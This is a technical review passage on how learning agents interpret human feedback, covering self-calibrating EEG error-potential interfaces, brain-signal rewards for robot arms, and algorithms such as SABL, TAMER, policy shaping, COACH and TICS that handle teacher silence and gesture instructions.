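The self-calibrating agent always identified its first task correctly, whatever the quality of the signals. The calibrated agents did so between 23% and 76% of the time. An agent with 200 calibration steps completed about as many correct tasks in 500 steps as the self-calibrating agent did, but it also completed many wrong ones. An agent with 400 calibration steps had little time left for any task. On the best recordings, the self-calibrating agent completed about 20 tasks, compared with more than 30 on artificial signals of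 similar quality.

Part of the gap in accuracy may come from freezing the decoders. Grizou and colleagues did not include a calibrated agent that kept learning from each completed task, which would have been a stronger baseline.

### Eight people and no calibration

Iturrate and colleagues tested the method live with eight people. Each watched a cursor on a five-by-five grid, with the goal marked on the screen. About every three seconds, the cursor jumped one cell up, down, left or right, or displayed a set of circles to signal that it had reached the goal. The participants had to judge each action as correct or incorrect without moving their eyes. The computer was given neither the goal nor any information about what either judgement looked like in that person's EEG. A session lasted 500 actions, about 50 minutes with rests, and the goal changed each time the cursor reached a target.

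As in the simulations, the agent trained a decoder for each possible goal, compared how well the decoders predicted the signals, and used an exploration bonus to favor informative actions. The live version also had to deal with two weaknesses, overconfidence and tied readings.

An earlier version had sometimes failed because it became too sure too soon. With few examples, a fitted Gaussian curve is only a rough estimate, and its density falls so fast away from the centre that one odd response can count for a great deal. Iturrate and colleagues therefore averaged over the possible means and spreads of the curve, which gives a Student's t distribution:

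$$p(e \mid l,\xi,D_{-i}) = t_{n-d}\left(e \,\Big|\, \mu_l,\ \frac{n+1}{n(n-d)}\,\Sigma_l\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of signals, $d$ is the number of features in each, and $\mu_l$ and $\Sigma_l$ are the mean and covariance of the signals with label $l$. The subscript $n-d$ is the number of degrees of freedom. When it is small, the curve has heavier tails, so it assigns extreme values a higher probability.

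Suppose each response is a single number with a spread of 1, centred on 0.5 after errors and on −0.5 after correct moves. Under a Gaussian, an ordinary response of 1.0 is 2.7 times as likely after an error as after a correct move, and a blink that produces a reading of 5.0 is 148 times as likely. Under a t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same scale, the ratio for the ordinary response is still 2.7, but the ratio for the blink is only about five. The t distribution approaches a Gaussian as the agent collects more signals.

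### Using signal power to break ties

Two goals can fit equally well with the meanings of "correct" and "wrong" swapped, as in the corridor. On the grid, the goal-reached action can break such ties, because it is wrong everywhere except at the goal. Iturrate and colleagues added a second way to do it. EEG responses to errors have more power on average than responses to correct actions, where the power of a response is the sum of its squared values. They multiply each goal's score by a ratio:

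$$\bar{P}(D_M \mid \xi) = P(D_M \mid \xi)\,\frac{p_w(\xi)}{p_c(\xi)}$$

The numerator is the average power of the signals classified as "wrong" by that goal's decoder, and the denominator is the average power of those classified as "correct". If two interpretations are the same except that these labels are swapped, the one whose "wrong" signals have more power gets the higher score.

The power ratio has a small effect. If one cluster has 1.3 times the power of the other, the score of one reading is multiplied by 1.3 and the score of its mirror image is divided by 1.3. This moves a tie from 0.50 to 0.63 on the normalised scale. Power alone would need a ratio of 3 to pass the threshold of 0.9 used in the simulations. The ratio enters the score only once, so it doesn't build up with more data as the other evidence does.

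Because it uses the ratio, the system starts with some knowledge of what the signals mean. That knowledge comes from earlier research on other people, so no one has to collect it again for a new user. If a person responded more strongly to correct moves than to errors, the ratio would bias the system slightly toward the wrong interpretation of their signals.

### What the eight people achieved

All eight people reached targets, but their results varied widely. The last two columns show simulations of standard calibration, using the signals recorded from the same people.

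| Person | Steps to first target | Correct targets | Wrong targets | Correct, simulated calibration | Wrong, simulated calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 16 | 2 | 10.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 131 | 9 | 1 | 5.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 265 | 3 | 1 | 1.78 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 232 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 132 | 5 | 3 | 2.60 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 142 | 10 | 0 | 4.62 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 79 | 4 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 240 | 6 | 0 | 5.91 | 0.05 |
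| Mean | 165 | 6.88 | 1.50 | 3.97 | 0.10 |

The first target took 165 steps on average and later ones took about 60, because the agent could reuse what it had learned about the signals. Sixty steps is close to the best that such noisy signals allow. A decoder trained on the true labels was right about 68% of the time on average. At that accuracy, picking one of 25 goals from the decoder's classifications takes at least 46 readings, and the cursor still has to travel to the goal.

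In the simulations of standard calibration, the researchers trained a decoder until its accuracy levelled off, which took 202 responses on average. They then let it steer with the remaining signals, and repeated this 100 times for each person. Including calibration, reaching the first target took 306 steps.

The self-calibrating system's lead comes almost entirely from skipping those 202 calibration steps. It reached one correct target every 73 steps over the whole session, and the simulated system reached one every 75 steps after calibration. The time spent on calibration would hardly matter in a session of several hours, but the difference in wrong targets might still matter.

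### Wrong targets and changed minds

About 18% of the targets that the cursor reached in the live sessions were wrong, compared with 2.5% in the simulations. Iturrate and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the decoder is unstable at first, the system reaches more targets and so has more chances to fail, and its exploratory moves may confuse the user. The second reason can't explain much, because the share of wrong targets was higher, not just the number. Also, nobody could become confused or tired in the simulations.

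If the system picks a wrong goal near the true one, the damage to the decoder is limited, because neighbouring goals share most of their labels. In every session, more than 90% of the labels were correct. For five people, a decoder trained on these labels was about as accurate as one trained on the true labels. For the other three, accuracy fell by about eight percentage points. Iturrate and colleagues think that such users might benefit from a few minutes of ordinary calibration before self-calibration takes over.

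Users also had to keep the same goal until the cursor reached a target. If somebody changes their mind halfway, no single goal fits all the signals. The agent may then take far longer to decide, or settle on one goal and mislabel the signals that belonged to the other. Iturrate and colleagues propose modelling two possible targets instead of one. This takes a lot of computation if the moment of the switch is also unknown, because 25 goals and 100 actions give about 60,000 combinations of first goal, second goal and switching point. A rule against changing goals would seriously restrict a wheelchair user who sees a friend and wants to turn round.

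### Spellers with a known rate of flashes

Brain-controlled spellers can use a constraint that the grid lacks. The user looks at a table of letters and concentrates on one while the rows and columns flash. A flash that includes the chosen letter produces a P300, a brain response to a rare and relevant event. The letter is in one of six rows and one of six columns, so one flash in six should produce a P300.

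This fixed rate shows which cluster of responses is which. Out of 120 flashes, about 20 should produce a P300, so a decoder that finds about 100 has swapped the two meanings. On the grid, the proportion of errors depends on how the agent moves the cursor. Iturrate and colleagues put it at about 80% when the cursor moves at random and below 10% when it heads almost straight for the goal. The larger cluster can therefore mean "wrong" early in a session and "correct" later, which is why the grid agent has to choose its actions carefully.

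*Integrating dynamic stopping, transfer learning and language models* (Kindermans et al., 2014) describes a speller that needs no calibration session. It starts from other people's data and adapts to the new user without labels. A language model predicts the likely next letters, and the speller stops flashing once it has enough evidence. It can also correct earlier letters as its decoder improves. Outside spelling, a designer would have to find other regularities to exploit, like the predictability of letters, and many tasks have none.

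### Robot arms trained with replayed brain signals

Two studies from 2025 use ErrPs to train simulated robot arms. In both, a decoder first learns from labelled examples to recognise the brain's response to an error. The decoder then stays fixed while the arm learns a task, and supplies part of the reward. Because the meaning of the signals is set in advance, the arm does not have to learn it.

Both also use a public dataset of 12 people. It appears to be the one that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe, in which a participant pressed a key to indicate a direction and a robot turned its head in that direction or a different one. The researchers replayed each person's old recordings through a decoder trained on the other 11 people, so none of the participants watched the arms.

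Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a robot arm to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. Decoder accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people. At each time step, the arm received a reward of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of an error that the decoder estimated, plus rewards for success and penalties for collisions. Late in training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm that got only the success rewards and collision penalties never succeeded, and one with a hand-designed reward for staying close to a good path succeeded in 54%.

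*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) changed the brain reward to $0.5-p$, so that it adds nothing when the decoder is uncertain ($p=0.5$). It also multiplied this reward by a weight and trained the arm for longer. Without brain signals, the arm succeeded in 22% of attempts. The success rate rose to 37% at a weight of 0.3 but fell to 14% at 0.5, although the arm had the fewest collisions at that weight. Too much weight on a noisy signal seems to have made the arm overcautious. Results varied a great deal between runs at every weight.

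Neither paper explains how the researchers paired the recordings with the arm's movements, so it is unclear what these success rates mean. If they replayed recordings regardless of what the arm was doing, the signals contained no information about its movements. If they replayed an error response after each bad movement, a program must already have judged which movements were bad. The studies would then provide useful evidence that an arm can learn from a program's judgments passed through a noisy decoder, but not that a person's brain can teach an arm to avoid obstacles.

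Live use would add a timing problem. The decoder examines a fixed stretch of EEG timed from the cursor's jump, but an arm moves continuously, so it may be unclear when an error begins. Yasuhara and Nambu note that when an error unfolds gradually, the negative peak tends to shrink and decoders become less accurate.

Robots have learned from live brain signals in simpler settings. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* reviews 13 studies, all done in laboratories. In one, a person made gestures whose meaning the robot did not know, and the robot learned which action each gesture called for by using ErrPs as its reward. There too, the meaning of the brain signal was fixed in advance, and the robot learned only the meaning of the gestures.

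### Decoders for new people

Another way to avoid calibrating each user is to train one decoder on many people and hope it works on new ones. *ERP-XTTN* (Wyman and Hirshfield, 2026) compared five decoders on people whose data were not used in training, with only three electrodes and a filter that could run live. Guessing would score a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct action with probability 0.5. The decoders did so with probability 0.83 to 0.86 on a dataset of 11 people and 0.73 to 0.79 on another of six.

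Results varied considerably from person to person, so a decoder that does well on average may work poorly for a particular user. The cut-off between "error" and "correct" also transferred to new people less well than the ranking of responses did, so a decoder may rank a new person's responses sensibly and still call too many of them errors. All the tests used recorded data.

The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) separates methods that use no data from the new person from those that adapt using the person's unlabelled signals. Self-calibration also uses unlabelled signals, but it gets its labels from the structure of the task instead of from other people. It could start from a decoder trained on other people, which would break ties between mirror-image readings much more reliably than the power ratio does. Labels from the task could then correct the decoder for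 the individual. The speller of Kindermans and colleagues already combines the two approaches this way.

### When attention is divided

In nearly all of these experiments, people only watched. Yasuhara and Nambu instead asked 25 people to keep a ball steady on a board while trying to move a cursor by imagining hand movements. The cursor went the wrong way in 30% of trials, whatever the person imagined. Balancing the ball did not measurably change the average ErrP, even when the ball was heavy and hard to control. But the accuracy of a decoder trained on trials without the ball fell from 67.6% to 60.7% when people balanced the heavy one.

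By the same calculation as for the grid, losing these seven percentage points would raise the minimum number of readings needed to pick one of 25 goals from 51 to 140. Yasuhara and Nambu recommend designing decoders that take the person's workload into account. However, training on data from the heavy-ball condition brought accuracy only to 61.3%, so the signal itself may be harder to read when people are busy.

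They also discarded every trial in which the ball left its marked area, because that mistake could itself have produced an ErrP. A system can't discard such moments as easily outside the laboratory. If a person drops a cup just as a robot makes a good move, the robot may record the move as wrong.

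## What it means when the teacher says nothing

An error-related potential follows an error whether or not the person means to teach. But someone teaching with a "good" button and a "bad" button sends a signal only by choosing to press one, and often presses neither. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged the moves of a Pac-Man player this way, and on average they stayed silent 30% of the time.

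What silence means depends on the teacher. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the example of dog trainers who hand out many treats and rarely punish. A dog with such a trainer can take a missing treat as a sign that it did something wrong. If the trainer only ever scolds, not being scolded means the dog did well. So even a learner that knows what the reward and punishment buttons mean still has to work out what silence means.

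### Four feedback strategies

Loftin and colleagues distinguish four feedback strategies by when the teacher usually responds:

| Strategy | After a correct action | After a wrong action | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | Nothing |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | The action was wrong |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | The action was correct |
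| Inactive | Silence | Silence | Very little |

Their model turns these habits into probabilities. The teacher first judges whether the action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. A teacher who thinks the action was correct stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ and otherwise gives a reward. A teacher who thinks it was wrong stays silent with probability $\mu^-$ and otherwise gives a punishment. The probability of silence is then

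$$p(\text{silence} \mid \text{correct}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$p(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

For a reward-focused teacher with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\mu^+ = 0.1$ and $\mu^- = 0.9$, the model gives these probabilities:

| Response | After a correct action | After a wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Punishment | 0.005 | 0.095 |
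| Silence | 0.14 | 0.86 |

### Updating on silence

Loftin and colleagues built this model into an algorithm called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. For each situation $o$, SABL stores the probability that each action $a'$ is the right one, starting with equal probabilities. It takes the most probable action $a$, waits for the response $f$ and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(a' \mid f) \;\propto\; P(a')\; p(f \mid o, a, a')$$

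The last factor is the probability of that response if $a'$ is the right action. It comes from the "correct" column of the table when $a'$ is the action just taken, and from the "wrong" column otherwise.

Suppose a virtual dog can run in four directions and gives each a 25% chance of being correct. It runs left, and a reward-focused teacher does nothing. This teacher has a 14% chance of staying silent after a correct move and an 86% chance after a wrong one. The weight for left being correct is 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035, and the combined weight for the other three directions is 0.75 × 0.86 = 0.645. Dividing each weight by their total lowers the probability for left from 25% to about 5% and raises it for each of the other directions to about 32%. The dog will try one of them next.

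If the dog assumes that the same teacher is punishment-focused, with the two silence rates swapped, silence after a run to the left raises the probability that left is correct from 25% to about 67%. After a second silent run to the left, the dog is 93% sure. It has stopped trying the other directions while the teacher waits for a correct run to reward.

Rewards and punishments don't cause this problem. A reward is 19 times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, whatever the silence rates are, because the factor $1-\mu^+$ cancels out. Silence from this reward-focused teacher is about six times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one, so it is weaker evidence than a punishment but still strong. A cautious designer can set $\mu^+$ equal to $\mu^-$, so that SABL assumes silence is equally likely in both cases and ignores it. This avoids the mistake but loses the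 evidence silence provides.

### Inferring an unknown strategy

A learner usually doesn't know its teacher's strategy in advance. I-SABL (inferring SABL) estimates this strategy from the teacher's past responses. If rewards and punishments have already shown which action is right in some situations, the learner can check how often the teacher stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations.

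In the full version, $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ can each take any value from 0 to 1, and all pairs of values are equally likely at first. I-SABL uses expectation maximisation, a method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and improving a guess that depends on them. It begins with a random guess at the right action for every situation. Under this guess, each past action was either correct or wrong, so the algorithm can weight every pair of silence rates by how well it explains the record. It then picks a new best action for each situation:

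$$\lambda(o) = \arg\max_a \left[\alpha\,(n^+_{o,a} - n^-_{o,a}) + \beta\, n^0_{o,a}\right]$$

Here $n^+_{o,a}$, $n^-_{o,a}$ and $n^0_{o,a}$ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed action $a$ in situation $o$. The algorithm repeats both steps until the chosen actions stop changing.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ share a common factor that doesn't affect the choice. Without it, $\alpha$ is $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.94 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. To get $\beta$, divide the probability of silence after a correct action by its probability after a wrong one, take the logarithm, and average the result over the plausible silence rates. If the record points firmly to the reward-focused teacher in the example, $\beta$ is about −1.8, so one reward outweighs one silence but not two.

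The inference is easier to follow with only three candidate strategies, which Loftin and colleagues use for larger tasks. Suppose the balanced, reward-focused and punishment-focused strategies are equally likely, with silence rates of 0.1 or 0.9 as before. Silence then has a probability of 0.37 whether the action was correct or wrong, so silence alone gives no evidence of which it was.

Now suppose that rewards have firmly taught the dog which way to run when a rat comes from the left. The dog can now tell that two of its earlier runs in that situation were wrong, and the teacher did not respond to either. These two silences raise the probability that the teacher uses a reward-focused strategy from 33% to 96%. If the teacher is then silent after a run in a new situation, the dog's belief that it ran the right way falls from 25% to about 6%, nearly as much as if the dog had known the strategy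 from the start.

This works because the two buttons have fixed meanings. If they didn't, a learner could swap "correct" with "wrong" and "reward-focused" with "punishment-focused" and explain the silences equally well. The known symbols in Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer's 2011 experiments served the same purpose.

### How people taught a virtual dog

Loftin and colleagues tested these ideas online. A cartoon dog stood in the middle of a field, and every two seconds a rat approached from one of 12 points around the edge. The dog ran up, down, left or right, and the teacher could reward it, punish it or do nothing. The dog had learned the task once it ran the right way for all 12 points.

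In the first two studies, the participants were volunteers from a university and from online groups for dog trainers. The researchers classified each session by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. They counted 93 balanced sessions, 125 reward-focused, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive. The 2014 conference paper by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, lists these as numbers of participants, but only 105 people completed a session, so many of them must have taught several dogs.

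The large share of reward-focused sessions partly reflects who took part. In the first study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. The researchers did not look for dog trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Across the first three studies there, 446 of 519 sessions were balanced and 59 were reward-focused. The researchers also showed the learner as a robot, a snake or an arrow, but found no significant difference in strategy.

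When the dog gave an audible cry after each punishment, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 10% to 14% without the cry. Loftin and colleagues conclude that such features of the task influenced people's choices, but they found no statistically significant difference. The studies with the cry were small, with 25 and 46 sessions.

Teachers made mistakes in about 8.5% of their explicit responses in the volunteer studies and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study. Some mixed up the buttons, and others responded too early or too late. These rates leave out silences, because nobody can tell whether a teacher who did nothing had misjudged the action or chose not to respond.

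### Teachers who change strategy

In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues looked for changes of strategy by splitting each session in half and classifying the halves separately. In the first volunteer study, the strategy stayed the same in 84.7% of sessions. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 15.6% of the sessions that began as reward-focused, often as the dog improved.

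Comparing halves can miss changes that matter to the learner. One participant began by rewarding every correct run and ignoring mistakes. As the dog got better, the participant rewarded correct runs only at random, so silence, which had meant "wrong" at first, came to mean very little. Another ignored early mistakes, because the dog was new to the task, but punished later ones.

A learner that assumes the teacher's strategy is fixed can lose what it has learned if the teacher stops rewarding an action once the dog has clearly learned it. Suppose SABL is 99% sure of the right action and expects the reward-focused teacher from the earlier example. One silence lowers its belief to 94%, a second to 72% and a third to 30%. I-SABL would gradually revise its estimate of $\mu^+$, but it fits a single pair of silence rates to the whole session, so the early rewards would slow the revision.

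### How much silence helps

The first volunteer study compared SABL with two algorithms that count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and choose the action with the highest average. SABL reached a fully correct policy in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% for the algorithm that ignores silence and 19% for the one that counts silence as 0.

SABL assumed a balanced strategy in this study, so it ignored silence too, and silence can't explain its lead. A more likely reason is that averages don't reflect the amount of evidence. An action with ten rewards and one mistaken punishment has an average of 0.82, so it ranks below an action with a single mistaken reward, which has an average of 1. SABL would rate the first action much higher. SABL also used only the last response to each run, so teachers could immediately correct a wrong button press, while the other two algorithms added up every press.

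The second volunteer study is a better test of whether silence helps, because it compared I-SABL with the version of SABL that ignores silence. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. The two took about equally long to get half or three-quarters of the situations right, and I-SABL pulled ahead only later, as one would expect if it first needs explicit responses to work out the teacher's strategy. But only 26 people completed a session, and most participants were dog trainers, who favour the strategy that makes silence informative. The benefit would probably be smaller with teachers like those on Mechanical Turk.

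Loftin and colleagues also tested the algorithms on a 15-by-15 grid with simulated teachers. The task combined one of 48 goals with one of four rules about which obstacles to avoid, making 192 possible tasks. This is the average number of steps that each algorithm took to identify the task:

| Simulated teacher | I-SABL | SABL assuming balanced | SABL assuming reward-focused | SABL assuming punishment-focused |
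|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | 65 | Failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs | 51 |

Ignoring silence more than doubled the time needed to learn from the two teachers who often stayed silent, and assuming the opposite of the teacher's actual strategy usually prevented learning. I-SABL did almost as well as the version that knew the strategy, except with the punishment-focused teacher. The teachers' responses came from the same model that the algorithms use, so the results show that the inference works when the model is right, but not how well the model fits people.

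I-SABL identified the task after about 15 responses from the punishment-focused teacher, compared with 54 from the reward-focused teacher. A punishment-focused teacher responds less often as the agent improves. Punishment-focused teaching is therefore the least tiring way to teach a learner that can interpret silence, but very few of the volunteers chose it.

### When most actions are good

Cederborg and colleagues tested whether instructions could change people's silence, and how a learner should interpret that silence. Participants first judged recorded Pac-Man games with no guidance about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged mirror images of the same games, so each person judged the same moves twice without noticing.

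A learner then played 1,000 games with each set of judgements. With the larger of the two differences between boards, it scored an average of 413 using the unguided judgements, 410 when people had been told that silence meant "could do better", and 371 when they had been told it meant "no mistake". Without any teacher, it averaged 354. Telling people that silence would count as approval therefore made their judgements much less useful.

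Yet the learner did better when it interpreted silence as "good", even with people who had been told the opposite. This seems to conflict with what reward-focused dog trainers did, since their silence usually meant "wrong". Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally mean silence as approval, but they also point to the recorded player's skill as another explanation. That player was much better than chance, and a learner that treated every recorded move as good did better than one that treated every move as bad.

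Bayes' rule shows how both findings can hold. If 90% of the moves are good, silence from the reward-focused teacher in the earlier example lowers the probability that a move was good only to 59%. The silence is evidence against the move, but "good" is still the better guess. A designer who tests only a skilled player could therefore wrongly conclude that silence means praise.

### Feedback as a number to predict

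SABL assumes that a reward is evidence about which action is right. Other methods interpret the same button press differently, so they also handle silence differently. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which learns to predict the number the teacher will give each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest prediction.

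Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER does not add up future rewards, because the teacher has already considered the consequences when judging the action. TAMER makes no update when the teacher says nothing. Knox and Stone explain that a silent teacher may not be paying attention, or may have stopped teaching because the agent already does what they want.

An agent that learns to predict the teacher's reward as a number can become less likely to repeat an action after being praised for it. Suppose TAMER predicts 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The agent stays still, and the teacher gives a mild reward of 1. If TAMER moves its prediction halfway towards that reward, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, and the agent starts moving. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) produced this effect on a real robot in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.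 They rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying near a ball, then once more in a slightly different scene, and it drove off.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat each response as a label that says whether the action was right. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and each label is correct with probability $C$, the probability that the action is right is

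$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C = 0.8$, one "right" label gives an 80% probability that the action is right, and two give 94%. The agent multiplies this probability by what it has learned from the rewards in its environment, such as points in a game. The formula treats labels as SABL does, with $C = 1-\varepsilon$. But it assumes the teacher is equally likely to respond to a right action and a wrong one, so silence is never informative.

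Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping with a simulated teacher in Pac-Man. On a scale where 0 is the result without a teacher and 1 is the best possible score, policy shaping scored 0.77 when the teacher always responded correctly, while adding the feedback to the game's points scored 0.54. When the teacher responded to only one action in ten, policy shaping did about as well as learning without a teacher, while adding the feedback to the points scored −0.47.

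In an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues, human teachers were more useful than a simulated one. The simulated teacher marked every departure from one winning strategy as bad, while people accepted other good moves. A label such as "wrong" can thus mislead a learner even when the teacher knows the game well, because the teacher may be judging the action against one particular plan.

### Feedback as a comparison with past behaviour

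MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people judge an action by comparing it with what the learner usually does. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a forbidden area. In the first two attempts, the dog either crossed the area, took a safe but slow route, or took the best route. In the third, it took the slow route, whatever it had done before. People rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, with 0 labelled "Do Nothing".

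The first step of the third attempt was the same for everyone, but its average rating depended on what the dog had done before. It was 9.8 after bad attempts, −18.3 after slow ones and −10.8 after good ones. This contradicts the assumption in TAMER, policy shaping and SABL that feedback depends only on the action.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

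The advantage of an action $a$ is the value of taking $a$ once and then following the current policy $\pi$, minus the value of following $\pi$ from the start. A mediocre action has a positive advantage while the agent usually does worse, but its advantage turns negative once the agent usually does better. When the agent always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, so a teacher who bases feedback on the advantage gradually stops giving praise as the agent learns.

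The COACH algorithm makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. This suits teachers who stop praising what the agent has already learned, and it avoids the loss of confidence that SABL had in the earlier example. SABL and policy shaping, however, keep counting old praise. A teacher who praised a mediocre action ten times because it was an improvement would have to criticise it ten times to cancel the effect.

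The ratings support the idea that past behaviour matters, but they don't match the advantage function exactly. A dog that repeats its usual slow route has an advantage of zero, yet people rated it −18.3. The advantage function also predicts the lowest ratings for the dog that got worse, but that dog did not get them. People seem to judge an action against the task as well as the dog's earlier behaviour.

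In simulations, each algorithm did best when the teacher gave feedback the way that algorithm assumed. With feedback based on the advantage function, COACH did best, while a simplified TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs. When the only feedback was a reward at the goal and penalties for forbidden cells, COACH did poorly until the researchers let each response apply to earlier actions too.

On a wheeled robot with a camera, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, and TAMER learned three of them. One of the researchers did the training and deliberately used strategies that suit COACH, so the test shows what a skilled teacher can achieve with COACH, but not whether an ordinary person could do the same.

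### Deliberate silence and people who step in

Recent work suggests that people stay silent for reasons that none of these models includes. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning. After each video, they asked how the person would help the robot, collecting 204 answers in all. Some people said they would deliberately hold back, which the researchers interpret as a way to encourage independence or test whether the robot had learned the task. A learner should not treat silence meant as a test as approval or criticism.

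In their answers, some people compared the robot with its earlier behaviour, saying for example that its aim had improved, while others compared it with what the task required. Both standards also seem to apply in the COACH experiment. Hilpert and colleagues asked only what people would do, so they could not measure how often real teachers withhold feedback.

Silence has a similar role when a person can take over a robot's controls but usually doesn't. *MILE* (2025) models when people step in, so the robot can also learn from the times they let it continue. In simulation, a few recordings with interventions were enough for near-optimal success on various tasks. But letting a robot continue may mean only that its behaviour is tolerable. Someone may let a robot carry a cup along either side of a table and still prefer one side. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) shows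 that interventions alone do not fully specify a task, and proposes that the robot also stay close to its previous policy. The paper's experiments did not include human teachers.

Learning what silence means also requires varied experience. *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention* (2026) studies a learner that chooses which examples to ask people about, when people may decline to answer. It finds that the questions must vary enough for the learner to estimate when people respond. Similarly, if the virtual dog only ever runs the right way, it can learn how often its teacher rewards success, but not whether the teacher would punish a mistake or ignore it.

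## Learning what commands mean from their results

The virtual dog could learn what silence meant because the reward and punishment buttons had fixed meanings. A robot can learn instructions in the same way if it has some other evidence of whether its actions were right. If it goes east after seeing a raised fist and the evidence shows that this was right, it can learn that the fist means "go east". With such evidence, it does not need the finite list of possible tasks that Grizou's method uses to interpret signals without any evidence of success.

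### The four parts of TICS

Najar and colleagues built TICS (Task-Instruction-Contingency-Shaping), a system for a robot that can detect a fixed set of gestures and treats them as instructions, but has to learn which action each one calls for. Evidence that an action succeeded comes from a reward function, a teacher who judges each action as correct or wrong, or both.

- The task model learns which action to take in each state. It stores a preference $p(s,a)$ for every action $a$ in every state $s$, and a higher preference makes the action more likely.
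- The contingency model counts how often each signal has appeared in each state and keeps the most frequent one. The teacher therefore doesn't have to repeat an instruction, and one mistaken gesture can't outweigh several correct ones.
- The instruction model stores a preference $p(i,a)$ for every action under every signal $i$, so it treats a raised fist as if it were a state.
- The shaping component decides which of the two sets of preferences to follow. It compares how far the most likely action is ahead of the second most likely one, first for the state and then for the signal, and follows the signal if its lead is larger.

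When the teacher responds to an action with $f = 1$ for "correct" or $f = -1$ for "wrong", the robot updates both sets of preferences by the same amount:

$$p(s,a) \leftarrow p(s,a) + \eta f \qquad\qquad p(i,a) \leftarrow p(i,a) + \eta f$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1 in the simulations. If the robot learns from a reward function instead, $f$ becomes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which measures how much better the action turned out than the robot expected.

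### One signal in many states

Suppose a robot in a maze can move in four directions, and a teacher raises a fist in ten different places where the right move is east. At the first of these places, the robot happens to go east and the teacher nods. The probability of going east at that place rises from 25% to 27%, and so does the probability of going east in response to a raised fist.

The robot has no experience of the second place, so all four moves are equally likely based on the place alone. East is more likely based on the fist, so the robot follows the fist, goes east and gets another nod. After one nod in each of the ten places, the probability of going east is 27% based on any one place alone, but 48% based on the fist.

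The savings grow with the number of states. On the largest version of the robot's sorting task, with 864 states and nine actions, a robot that learns each state separately must learn 7,776 preferences. With nine signals, it must learn only 81 preferences for the signals and one signal for each state, 945 items in all. If the teacher used a different signal in every state, there would be no savings.

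### How much instructions save

Najar and colleagues simulated two tasks. In one, a robot sorted plain and patterned objects, and in the other it found its way through a maze. The simulated teacher always preferred one action in each state and used one signal for it. The table gives the number of steps within which 99% of sessions had learned the task:

| Evidence of success | Sorting, no instructions | Sorting, with instructions | Maze, no instructions | Maze, with instructions |
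|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's feedback | 503 | 103 | 393 | 39 |
| Reward function | 2,476 | 1,298 | about 25,000 | 3,011 |

With a reward function and no instructions, 716 of the 1,000 sorting sessions never reached the shortest solution, so the figure of 2,476 covers only the other 284.

Instructions also reduced the teacher's work. The maximum number of signals needed in a session, counting both feedback and instructions, fell from 563 to 159 for sorting and from 568 to 227 for the maze. These totals are based on a teacher who can see which signal the robot has stored for each state and gives an instruction only when that signal is missing or wrong.

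Missing instructions did little harm when the teacher judged every action. The robot learned the maze within 113 steps when half the states had an instruction, and within 349 when a tenth had one. But when the robot had a reward function and no feedback, instructions in half the states raised the number of steps from about 25,000 to 67,000. Many places in the maze have two equally good moves. If the teacher signals "east" where north is just as good, and the robot has already learned from the reward to go north, it concludes that the signal means "north". It then goes the wrong way where east is the only good move. The problem disappeared in a maze with one best move per state, and also when the teacher gave feedback, which can correct the misreading.

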